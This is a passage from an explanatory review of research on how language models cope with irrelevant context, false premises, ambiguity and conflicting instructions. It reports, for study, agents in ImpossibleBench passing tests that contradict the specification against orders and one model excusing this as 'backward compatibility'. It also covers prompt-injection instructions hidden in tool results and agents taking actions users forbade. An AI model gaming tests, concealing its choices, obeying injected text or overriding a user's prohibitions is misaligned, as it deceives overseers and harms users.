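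The advice to save is also somewhat relevant. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and earns her money back in ten months, so her revenue must be $4,000 a month. When the advice was added, the model's answer changed to $4,625, which is what Kim would need if she saved a fifth of her profit and used the rest to recover the $25,000. The model had apparently treated the advice as a condition of the problem, and a careless person might do the same.

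The suggested number is a hint, because it is a claim about the answer phrased as a question, and it would have helped if it had been right. In the example, the correct answer is that Bob weighs 160 pounds, and the other answer listed is 171.43, which is close to the suggested 175. A model that makes this mistake may have understood the problem but given too much weight to the asker's suggestion.

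Additions meant to be harmless often change the meaning of a problem. Rajeev and colleagues checked the altered problems that R1 had answered wrongly during their search, and only 60 per cent still had their original meaning.

Responses also got longer. With an added sentence, 28.0 per cent of R1's responses were more than one and a half times their original length, 16.2 per cent were more than twice as long, and 4.8 per cent were more than four times as long. For OpenAI's o1, the shares were 26.4, 9.9 and 1.3 per cent. The smaller model did worst, with about a third of its responses more than doubling in length. The user pays and waits for these extra tokens even when the answer is right. Some of the increase is probably ordinary variation, since a model's responses to the same problem differ in length from run to run.

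According to Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat*, the version of the study at the COLM 2025 conference found increases of up to 700 per cent in the odds of a wrong answer on other models. Without the baseline, readers can't tell whether that means a rise from 1 to 8 per cent or from 10 to 80 per cent.

### Documents, conversations and purpose-written distractors

In practice, irrelevant text is more likely to come from a search result or an old conversation than from a stray sentence. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, a benchmark built from 11 existing datasets. These cover questions about documents, reasoning problems, tool use, and what the researchers call alignment, which includes a test of social bias. The researchers tested models on every question under four conditions: alone, with a random document, with a random earlier conversation, and with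 a distractor that another model had written to resemble the question. They filtered out cases in which the added text might have helped.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average score of 77.8 on the questions alone. It scored 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a random conversation, and 48.0 with a purpose-written distractor. These averages are harmonic means, which for n scores are

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ).

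A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so one very low score can pull the whole harmonic mean down. The drop of up to 80 per cent that the abstract reports for "state-of-the-art models" comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters. On a test of tool use in a shop, its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8 with purpose-written distractors. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of its other ten scores add up to only 0.49. Its harmonic mean was therefore 11 / 1.74, or 6.3, although the ordinary mean of the same scores is 26.8. With distractors, the model's harmonic mean fell by 81 per cent and its ordinary mean by 45 per cent. The gap is smaller for Gemini, whose harmonic mean fell by 38 per cent and whose ordinary mean fell by 29 per cent, from 80.2 to 57.0.

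Lee and colleagues mistakenly write that random distractors lowered Gemini's score on the bias test from 94.0 to 60.5. Their results table gives 60.5 for the purpose-written distractors, 90.0 for random documents and 84.0 for random conversations. Random text did more damage on a test about survival instinct, where a random conversation lowered Gemini's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

The purpose-written distractors lowered scores most on questions whose answers had to come from documents. Gemini's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 and from 87.3 to 37.4 on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition maths. An invented passage on the right subject resembles the evidence the model has to find, so it is closer to a misleading hint than to the fact about cats. Tools raised the models' scores on clean questions, but when distractors were present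 the models scored lower with tools than without them. The researchers think the agents relied too much on tool results and carried early mistakes into later steps.

They also found that the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models used for reasoning and the fewer questions they got right. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models were not reasoning more just because they had more text to read. The resemblance may have caused both the longer reasoning and the errors, in which case cutting the reasoning short might not have helped.

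Special prompts made little difference, and training on worked examples usually made the models worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a program rewards the good ones, improved most scores even when the reward depended only on the final answer. But a model can get the answer right from memory or by luck, without finding the useful part of the context, so the researchers added a reward for quoting or paraphrasing that part in the reasoning. With purpose-written distractors, the average for a small Qwen3 model rose from 24.6 to 31.5 with the answer reward alone and to 33.4 with both. The average for a larger Qwen3 model rose from 41.6 to 42.3 and 44.4. The paper also reports a much bigger gain for the small model with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but this seems to be a mistake, because the harmonic mean of the eleven scores behind the higher figure is about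 44.6.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of pure irrelevance in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*. They added true but irrelevant items to 506 images, such as charts and diagrams, and people checked that the right answer to each question had stayed the same. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6 to 78.1 per cent. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 percentage points and the reasoning version 4.0. Five reasoning models built on the older Qwen2.5-VL lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the original. When the researchers blurred the images or added visual noise instead, the reasoning models were about as robust as the originals. This suggests that the reasoning models perceive the images equally well but are more likely to base their reasoning on something irrelevant in them.

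The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well do better, and GPT-5's loss of 3.5 points is already fairly small.

### Missing and false premises

A careful solver given an unsolvable problem explains what is missing. Fan and colleagues deleted a number from each of 582 school maths problems and used GPT-4o to judge whether models noticed. DeepSeek R1's responses averaged 1,226 tokens on the complete problems and 3,246 on the incomplete ones, yet it pointed out that information was missing only 16.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, used about 200 tokens on both versions and pointed out the missing information 46.9 per cent of the time. When asked only for the value of *a*, R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

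The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that training for reasoning does not teach critical thinking. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, identified the missing premise in 55.7 per cent of cases, more than any of the ordinary models. When the question was plainly unrelated to the text before it, such as one about pencils after a story about cookies, R1 flagged the mismatch 84.3 per cent of the time. The reasoning models often detected a missing premise early on but kept guessing at what the user might have meant, so it seems they failed to stop more than they failed to detect the problem.

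All of those models are now old. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) found a related weakness in four small open models. A model may correctly reply that a passage doesn't say how many settlements the Normans controlled. But when asked for the total population "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants", it answers 4,800. The passage still doesn't support those figures, but the question now supplies enough numbers to calculate an answer.

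Madiraju tested this by adding unsupported premises to maths problems. Some, such as a person's birthplace, were useless for the calculation, while others, such as a price, could be used in it. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, flagged the question as unanswerable in 90.7 per cent of cases with a useless premise and 78.7 per cent with a usable one. For the smallest model, the figures were 85.3 and 55.3 per cent.

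Using the price is not necessarily an error. People often ask what would follow if something were true, and none of the prompts in the main experiment told the models to reject premises that the source did not support. A user who writes "given that she sells each for $3" is entitled to choose the premise of her own question. Web pages and other agents have no such right, and Madiraju points out that accepting unsupported premises from them is a risk.

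A premise that contradicts known facts is a clearer test. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports how models responded to false claims as questions increasingly took them for granted, on a scale of five levels. The accuracy of Qwen3 8B fell from 74.7 per cent at the lowest level to 36.5 per cent at the highest without reasoning, and from 80.0 to 55.2 per cent with it. Reasoning helped less with gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model, whose accuracy fell to 29.6 per cent with medium reasoning and 15.5 per cent with reasoning off. Reasoning helped both models in these tests, unlike in the tests with irrelevant images.

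A model can also be given a false premise in someone else's working. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) put mathematical errors into the intermediate steps of a solution and had models continue from there. Accuracy fell by 56 per cent for Gemma 3 4B and 7 per cent for GPT-5.2, but did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Larger models seem to check what they receive more often, or at least to recover from the errors.

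Invented false premises may be easier to spot than those people really hold. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. The researchers tried to identify these questions by measuring five models' confidence in their answers. This method scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound worked only moderately well. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and questions with a false premise 0.84.

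Telling a model to check every premise first can make its answers worse if it checks them poorly. When Madiraju instructed the smallest model to decide whether to answer, ask or reject before doing anything else, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8 to 39.2 per cent. It also rejected fewer contradictory questions, 5 per cent instead of 30. This result comes from one prompt on one small model. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) claims more broadly that weak checking of presuppositions harms performance on general questions.

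### Whether models ask

Ambiguity is often easier to deal with than a false premise because the person who wrote the question usually knows what she meant, but models rarely ask her. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on a sample of 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous questions left out a date ("Who was the president?") or a place, and others used a name that several people share. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 per cent. When given only the question, the models almost always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved documents made all the models more accurate but less likely to ask.

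The title implies that the models recognise ambiguity but don't point it out. That may be too strong, since many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would get all the ambiguous ones right. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest.

More recent models ask more often, though not consistently. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a test in which agents were given incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked a question 43 per cent of the way through its actions, by which time an agent may have done much work based on a wrong guess.

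Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. They collected 203 cases in which a researcher disliked such an agent's answer and rewrote the question. In 176 of them, the final version included information missing from the first, usually a limit on the subject or a precise technical term. They then removed this kind of information from questions in three benchmarks. On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 per cent of runs, depending on the benchmark, and showed no sign of detecting the missing information in 55 to 74 per cent.

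The resulting reports were no less faithful to their sources, but they answered a different question. One original question was about using a drug in a nebuliser to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsillectomy, one of the agents wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, although a user who checked the citations would have found nothing wrong.

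*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent tests. It covered five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families in four harnesses, the programs that supply an agent's context and carry out its tool calls. Each of the 48 tasks had one complete version and six incomplete ones. In one task, the complete version asks for a line count, an ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and another names the file but not what to produce. Each combination of model, harness and task version was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded if it finished the intended task and followed all its rules.

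| Version of the task | Success (%) | Agent asked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Agents that asked questions got no reply, which lowered their success rates. To correct for this, the researchers estimated the success rates if every run with a question had continued like a run on the complete task. With a missing goal, the estimate was 36.6 per cent, up from the measured 12.5 per cent. With missing constraints, it was only 3.2 per cent because so few agents asked.

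The zero for missing constraints overstates how badly the agents did. They finished 77.5 per cent of these tasks but always broke a rule that nobody had told them about, and nothing in the request showed that a rule was missing. Still, some of those rules protected secret data, and a careful employee might have hesitated before opening such files even without a rule. In one group of runs with GLM-5.3, 84 per cent of those without stated constraints finished the task but also exposed secret or internal information.

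How often a model asks also depends on the harness, the software around the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 per cent of the incomplete runs in one harness and 3.0 per cent in another, so a figure such as "asks in 15 per cent of cases" means little unless the harness is also given. GPT-5.6 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the paper came out, but on this evidence, models released in 2026 still guess much more often than they ask.

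### When to guess and when to ask

Guessing is often the right thing to do. Almost every request leaves something out, and an assistant that asked about all of it would be useless. A rough rule compares the costs. If the likeliest reading is correct with probability p, a wrong guess costs w and a question costs q, then guessing is cheaper when

(1 − p) × w < q.

Suppose the workshop's assistant is 90 per cent sure that "12/03/2027" means 12 March. If a wrong date would leave a mechanic idle for a day at a cost of £150, guessing has an expected cost of £15, so asking is worth a minute of the owner's time. If she only wants a rough summary of her open orders, a wrong date does little harm and the assistant can guess. The rule also explains why agents should ask before they delete files or send messages, since a wrong guess can do great harm.

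The rule assumes that the model can tell how likely its reading is, and often it can't. Tang and colleagues distinguish the correct answers from those a particular model knows. A model that has learned about both *Jungle Book* films can recognize that the question has two answers, and should ask which film the user means. A model that knows only the 2016 film will name Scarlett Johansson, apparently with good reason, because it has no other answer to offer. A model that knows neither film should say that it doesn't know. The researchers found that larger, more capable models generally know more of the correct answers, so these models should have reason to ask more often.

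Stating an assumption and going ahead lets the user correct it easily, but the evidence for this compromise is weaker than one might expect. In three of the four comparisons by Wen and colleagues, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign the agent had noticed a gap. Stating the assumption probably didn't cause the greater loss, because agents are more likely to notice a gap when it is large, and any guess is then more likely to be wrong. The scores also measured whether a report answered the original question, so they didn't reflect the benefit of making a wrong guess easy to spot. But a user who has to read a long report before she finds the assumption loses much of that benefit, and a short question at the start would have served her better.

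Models also need to ask questions that are worth answering. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small model trained to ask about incomplete software tasks, with rewards for questions that matter to the task and that the user can answer. Its questions led to as many solved tasks as GPT-5's did, though it asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Another training method, *CLEAT* (2026), produced an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, the agent correctly judged whether a question was necessary in 84 per cent of cases. These results suggest that the low rates of asking elsewhere come largely from how developers train models and set up agents, which is easier to change than a lack of ability.

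## Contradictory requirements

A request can be clear but impossible to carry out. Suppose the supplier's terms contain a 60-word clause on late deliveries, and the workshop's owner tells her assistant to quote the clause in full and answer in at most 50 words. No reply can do both, unless she meant the limit to cover only the assistant's own words. So the assistant has to give up one of her demands, with or without telling her.

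### Impossible, difficult and ranked demands

Write S(A) for the set of all replies that satisfy a demand A. Two demands A and B contradict each other if

S(A) ∩ S(B) = ∅,

which means that no reply belongs to both sets. If the owner raised her limit to 65 words, the demands would be compatible, but the assistant would have only five words left for its answer and would probably often run over. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call a contradictory pair a hard conflict, and a pair that is difficult but possible to follow together a soft conflict.

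Contradictory demands can also come from people with different authority. If the company that built the assistant had set the 50-word limit in the system prompt, the limit would take priority under the instruction hierarchy, and the assistant would not need to ask the owner which demand she preferred. A soft conflict only takes more care to resolve, without ranking the demands or asking about them. An assistant that mistakes a soft conflict for a hard one will drop a demand that it could have met.

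### Four ways to answer an impossible request

The assistant could ask the owner whether she would rather have a short answer or the whole clause. It could tell her that the clause alone runs to 60 words, then either quote it in full or summarise it in 50. It could also quote or summarise the clause without mentioning the problem. Or it could meet neither requirement, for example by writing a 55-word paraphrase, which is too long and isn't a quotation.

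For a quick question about late deliveries, the second response is probably the best. The owner gets something she can use at once, and she knows what to ask for if the assistant chose wrongly. If the assistant is about to send its answer to a customer, asking a question first is worth the delay.

When an assistant doesn't mention that two requirements conflict, some replies are worse than others. Suppose an owner asks for a contract clause to be quoted in full in a reply of at most 50 words, but the clause is too long to fit. If the assistant quotes the whole clause and writes 70 words, she can see that the reply is too long. If it cuts the clause to stay within 50 words, she has to compare the quotation with the original to find out, and the missing words may be the ones that limit the supplier's liability. A test that only counts satisfied requirements would give both replies one out of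 two.

### Noticing a conflict and mentioning it

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, measured separately whether models notice conflicting requirements and whether they tell the user. They wrote 100 instructions for emails, plans, stories, reviews, articles and answers to general questions. GPT-4o then added constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style to each instruction, and proposed further demands that contradicted them. Annotators checked these conflicts and revised doubtful ones, such as "150–200 words" against "brief". In one example, an email must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten, and must open both with a standard greeting and with an apology. GPT-4o simply wrote an email, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the contradictions and asked which version the user wanted.

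To measure noticing, the researchers asked each model directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. They scored the answers with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of conflicts the model correctly reported, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of conflicts it missed. To measure telling, they gave models the conflicting instructions as ordinary requests and recorded what happened.

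| Model | Noticing when asked (F1, %) | Told the user, with one or two conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.3 | 45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 84.9 | at most 2.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 per cent includes 36 per cent of cases where it asked for clarification and 9 per cent where it made a choice and said so. DeepSeek R1 scored highest for noticing conflicts, at 91.5, but usually didn't mention them when it carried out the request. More conflicts made some models more likely to mention a problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 64 per cent of cases when an instruction contained five or six conflicts.

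The F1 scores look better than they are, because a model that always answered "yes" would get about 66. They also don't show whether a model missed conflicts or reported ones that weren't there. On five of the nine kinds of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88.5, which is what a model gets if it finds all 100 conflicts but also reports conflicts in 26 of the 100 instructions that have none. Its other four scores fit the same 26 false alarms, so it missed almost no conflicts but wrongly reported them in about a quarter of the conflict-free instructions.

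Models' failure to ask about conflicting instructions is harder to fix with a prompt because the prompt also causes false alarms. GPT-4o asked about only 1 per cent of instructions containing a single conflict. When He and colleagues told it to look for conflicts and ask about them, it asked about 96 per cent, but also about 40 per cent of instructions with no conflict. Claude 3.5 Haiku did somewhat better, asking about 84 per cent of the instructions with a conflict and 22 per cent of those without. Users who get needless questions that often will soon turn such a feature off.

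The same gap appears when the demands are less precise. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing personas at once, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse, and asked ordinary questions, such as whether to bet a day's income on the horses. Models raised the conflict in 96 per cent of replies when asked whether the personas were compatible. Half of the replies to the ordinary questions did not mention it, and only 7 per cent included a statement that nobody could fully satisfy both personas. All eight pairs of personas were opposites, so the 96 per cent may partly reflect a tendency to find tension in any pair.

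These models followed one persona and dropped the other in 45 per cent of their replies, compromised in 30 per cent, answered separately for each in 23 per cent and refused in 2 per cent. When told to be both a buyer and a seller, they leaned towards the buyer in 62 per cent of their compromises. A user who saw only the finished answer would have had trouble noticing this.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When two instructions conflicted, at most 2.92 per cent of the replies that followed one of them flagged or hedged the conflict. That figure is very low, even allowing that it excludes replies that only asked which instruction to follow and that a search for key phrases will miss some warnings.

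Users also cannot predict well which demand a model will follow. He et al. found that models were more likely to follow a demand when it came later in the instruction. Laddha et al. found the opposite when two conflicting lines were in the same message: of the replies that followed either line, 72 to 95 per cent followed the first. That share was only 23 to 63 per cent when the lines were in separate messages. The two teams used different models and tasks, so both results may be right. The assistant would tend to quote the late-delivery clause in full under He et al.'s result, and to stay within 50 words under Laddha et al.'s same-message result.

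Failing to mention a contradiction matters more when a model takes actions. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested agents that received saved notes about the user and a skill file, which is a developer's written procedure for a job. In one scenario, the notes give an old server as the place to put new software, the skill file gives the server that replaced it, and the user just asks the agent to start. Three open-weight models failed to mention the contradiction in 89 per cent of 1,383 runs. When a model called a tool, it wrote nothing alongside the call in 98.8 per cent of cases. The test would miss an explanation given only after the agent finished, but by then the software would already be on the wrong server.

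### Compatible demands that are hard to combine

Most long prompts contain no outright contradiction, but models still fail to meet all their demands. Elder and colleagues gave models 538 questions with up to ten instructions about form, such as a minimum length, a banned word or a rule against commas. They excluded contradictory combinations and used a program to check whether the models followed each instruction. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88 per cent of its instructions when there were two and 66 per cent when there were ten. For the weaker Mixtral 8x7B, the rate fell from 56 to 39 per cent. These rates are for individual instructions. If Llama's failures were independent, it would follow all ten in less than 2 per cent of its replies (0.66¹⁰).

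The researchers suspected soft conflicts. A reply of 300 words that never repeats a word is possible, for instance, but very hard to write. To measure the tension in a set of k instructions, they tested the instructions in pairs and calculated

c = (1/k) · Σ cᵢⱼ over all i ≠ j,

where cᵢⱼ is how often the model broke at least one of the two instructions i and j. The average score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten, and Elder and colleagues take this as part of the reason why models do worse on longer lists.

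That conclusion needs some care because the formula divides a sum of k(k − 1) terms by k, so the score grows with k − 1 even if the average pair gets no harder. Dividing the score by k − 1 gives 0.24 for two instructions and 0.23 for ten, so the longer lists scored higher because they had more pairs, not because their pairs were more in tension. The measure also counts failures on instructions that the model would have broken anyway. A cleaner test would compare how often a model follows each instruction alone with how often it follows both when they are given together.

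Among lists of the same length, those with higher conflict scores had lower success rates. The correlation was −0.79 for lists of two instructions and −0.37 for lists of ten. A strong correlation is nearly guaranteed for two instructions, because the score then measures failures on the same pair. Conflicts between pairs therefore probably explain some of the failures, but many remain unexplained, and some of those may come from combinations of three or more instructions. For example, limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the length of each sentence can be hard to meet together even when any two are easy.

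Revising a reply also helps with soft conflicts, though no revision could fit the 60-word clause into 50 words. When Llama wrote five revised versions of a reply and a model picked the best, the success rate with ten instructions rose from 66 to 70 per cent. When a perfect checker picked instead, the rate reached 75 per cent.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Programmers often give a coding agent both a written specification of what a program should do and tests that compare its output with the expected results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made the two conflict. It used 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software. One version of each task changed a single expected result, so that, for example, a function whose correct answer is 2 had to return 3. Another version kept the correct test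 and added one that contradicted it.

A program that follows the specification fails these tests. The main instructions told the agents that the specification took priority, that they must not change the tests, and that they should stop and explain if they found a flawed test. So an agent could pass only by disobeying its instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result. On those with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent. Pass rates were much lower on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of those with one changed result.

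A pass shows which demand the agent dropped and that it did not stop to report the conflict, but the agent may still have said something about its choice. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 justified behaviour that contradicted the task by calling it "backward compatibility". That explanation gives a reason for the change without disclosing that the test and the specification disagreed. A failed test does not show that an agent was open about the conflict either, because the agent may have tried to satisfy the false test without succeeding. The pass rates are therefore only a rough guide to silent choices, and they probably miss some.

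The wording of the prompt greatly affected pass rates on the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85 per cent under the two loosest prompts. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5 passed 1 per cent and o3 passed 33 per cent. The loosest prompt included an instruction to pass all the tests, so the agents had incompatible instructions, and passing the tests was one way to choose between them. But they behaved similarly under the second-loosest prompt, which did not include that instruction. On SWE-bench, where agents work through many files, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's pass rate only from 54 to 66 per cent.

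Agents also need a way to stop. In the usual setup, they could submit up to ten times and learned after each failure which tests had gone wrong. When the researchers let them end the task by submitting a phrase that called for a human, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. For the OpenAI models at least, many of the silent choices seem to have occurred because the usual setup gave the agents no other good way to end the task.

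### When the demands have different ranks

Under the instruction hierarchy, a model should settle a conflict between requirements of different rank without asking anyone. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested how reliably models do this. Their benchmark has 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 controls without one. In 499 of the conflicts, a user contradicts the system prompt, and in the other 1,824, a tool result contains an instruction that would interfere with the user's request. They ran 32 model configurations on every scenario five times. A model counted as compliant if it followed the higher-ranked requirement.

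Overall compliance ranged from 32.9 per cent for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8 per cent for GPT 5.4. The mean was 84.6 per cent when the user contradicted the system and 69.6 per cent when a tool result contradicted the user. On the controls, the corresponding means were 96.6 and 98.3 per cent, so the models could generally do the tasks and the conflicts lowered compliance.

The averages depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. Against instructions in tool results, proprietary models averaged 79.3 per cent and open-weight models 55.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 per cent in these scenarios and 93.1 per cent in conflicts between system and user. Grok 4.20 scored nearly the same in system-user conflicts, 92.7 per cent, but only 61.2 per cent against instructions in tool results. The tool-result scores are more relevant when choosing a model to read email.

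McCauley and colleagues also sorted the scenarios by the requirement involved. They tested rules about topics only against users, and interference with the task only through tools.

| What the model had to uphold | User against system (%) | Tool result against user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8 | – |
| Permitted targets and settings of a tool call | 91.5 | 76.7 |
| Wording, language and format of the reply | 84.5 | 49.8 |
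| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Limits on disclosing information | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| Limits on which tools to use | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| The user's task and its steps | – | 66.6 |

When users contradicted the system prompt, models failed most often on restrictions on tool use. They upheld a ban on one tool 89.5 per cent of the time but a ban on all tools only 53.2 per cent of the time. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool result, models failed most often on the form of the reply. An instruction in a document to reply in another language worked more than half of the time, while models resisted 94.0 per cent of attempts to make them close other people's support tickets.

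Many of the failures on form hardly involved a contradiction. A user who asks for a summary of a web page has not ruled out a disclaimer at the end, and a reply can contain both. Adding the disclaimer is a failure only because tool results have no authority of their own under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, so the 49.8 per cent figure partly measures how well models have learned that rule. False reporting does contradict the user's request, since a user who asks what a document contains wants the truth. Models resisted instructions to misstate the contents only 45.4 per cent of the time.

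A model could often comply by refusing to do anything. To see how common this was, the researchers had a judge model examine 10,000 compliant replies from the tool scenarios. It rated 79 per cent of them as fully completing the user's task and 17 per cent as mostly completing it, so few of the compliant replies were refusals.

A user's request can conflict with a developer's rule even if the user doesn't know the rule exists. If a developer has banned the word "example", a user may ask the model directly to say it, or indirectly, by asking for "a couple of examples" of something. Average compliance was 85.8 per cent with direct requests and 83.1 per cent with indirect ones, though the drop for Grok 4.20 was ten points.

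The system role may protect an instruction less than expected. Laddha and colleagues sent the same line first as a system message and then as a user message labeled with its source. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the line over a conflicting instruction less often when it was a system message. This held for all 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode, with differences of 6 to 49 percentage points.

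### Up to twelve ranks

Agents may receive instructions from more sources than the usual three or four ranks can describe. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* describes 853 tasks in which each conflicting instruction has a numbered rank, and the lowest number takes priority. In the coding tasks, one instruction may call for indenting with two spaces, another for four and a third for tabs. The tasks use up to twelve ranks, which the researchers assigned at random so that a model can't guess which instruction has priority from what the instructions are about.

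Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 42.7 per cent of the tasks correct. GPT-5.4 got 39.4 per cent, although OpenAI had reported more than 99 per cent for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. The two GPT figures are hard to compare because a model passed a many-rank task only if it satisfied every winning instruction, and tasks outside coding had about 13 of these on average. A model that followed each of the 13 correctly 93 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass 0.93¹³, or about 39 per cent, of the tasks.

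A better-controlled comparison kept the number of winning instructions the same while going from six ranks with no conflicts to twelve ranks with up to eleven conflicts. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, with the smallest drop for a small Qwen model and the largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The longer lists also gave the models more text to read, so ranking may not account for the whole loss.

GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks rose from 15.5 per cent without reasoning to 60.9 per cent with a high level of reasoning. The model seems able to work out which instructions win but prone to mistakes when it answers without reasoning. Accuracy on these tasks also fell when the researchers expressed the same order with scores instead of ranks, so that the highest number won. The drop was 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who wants many ranks would do better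 to resolve some of the conflicts in ordinary software before they reach the model.

### Where a fixed ranking gives no answer, or the wrong one

Even a complete ranking of instructions, of the kind OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes, can settle a conflict between two demands only if their ranks differ. The limit of 50 words and the request for the full clause both come from the workshop's owner, so an assistant that followed the ranking perfectly would still have no basis for choosing between them.

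OpenAI's rule that the later of two equally ranked messages wins is reasonable across a long conversation, because people change their minds. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) describes a user who asks for a summary of unread emails without senders' names, for privacy, and then gives a conflicting instruction. If the user asks who wrote one of the emails, the new request plainly replaces the old rule. But if the user asks for a table with a sender column to pass on to a colleague, they may have forgotten the rule, and following the later message would then expose the names the rule was meant to protect. Within a single sentence, the assistant can infer even less from the order, because the owner could have put her two demands the other way round and meant the same thing.

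Sometimes nobody has decided which of two conflicting instructions should take precedence. The saved notes and skill files in Pandey's tests usually reach a model in the same part of the context, but they come from separate pieces of software whose makers never agreed on a ranking. When Pandey added a sentence giving the skill file absolute precedence, the larger two of the three models followed the skill file more often.

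The extra sentence also made one model more likely to take actions the user had forbidden. In some scenarios the user's notes prohibited an action that would be hard to undo, such as changing a database without approval, while the skill file required it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took the forbidden action in 28 per cent of runs without the extra sentence and in 90 per cent with it. Each figure comes from only 39 runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The other two models usually took the action with or without the sentence. A developer who adds such a sentence to settle conflicts over server addresses probably isn't thinking about a user's prohibitions. Pandey argues that the prohibition should win, because an agent can still take a postponed action later but often can't undo one it has taken. But always ranking saved notes above the skill file would also be risky, since an agent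 might then ignore a security update because the user once did things differently.

A fixed order of roles can also give authority to the wrong input. McCauley and colleagues describe a system prompt that tells an assistant to obey a permission checker before it carries out a user's request. Although the checker is a tool, its decision should prevail because the system prompt gave it that authority. A web page that only claims to contain such a decision has no such authority.

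The hardest cases for a ranking are those that the author of the higher-ranked instruction did not foresee. The company behind the workshop's assistant wants dates written out in full, presumably so that nobody confuses 12 March with 3 December. The owner asks for the delivery date so she can paste it into a booking page that accepts only digits. Under the ranking, the assistant should give her "12 March 2027", which the page will reject. The company is unlikely to have wanted that, and a sensible employee would give her the digits and name the month beside them.

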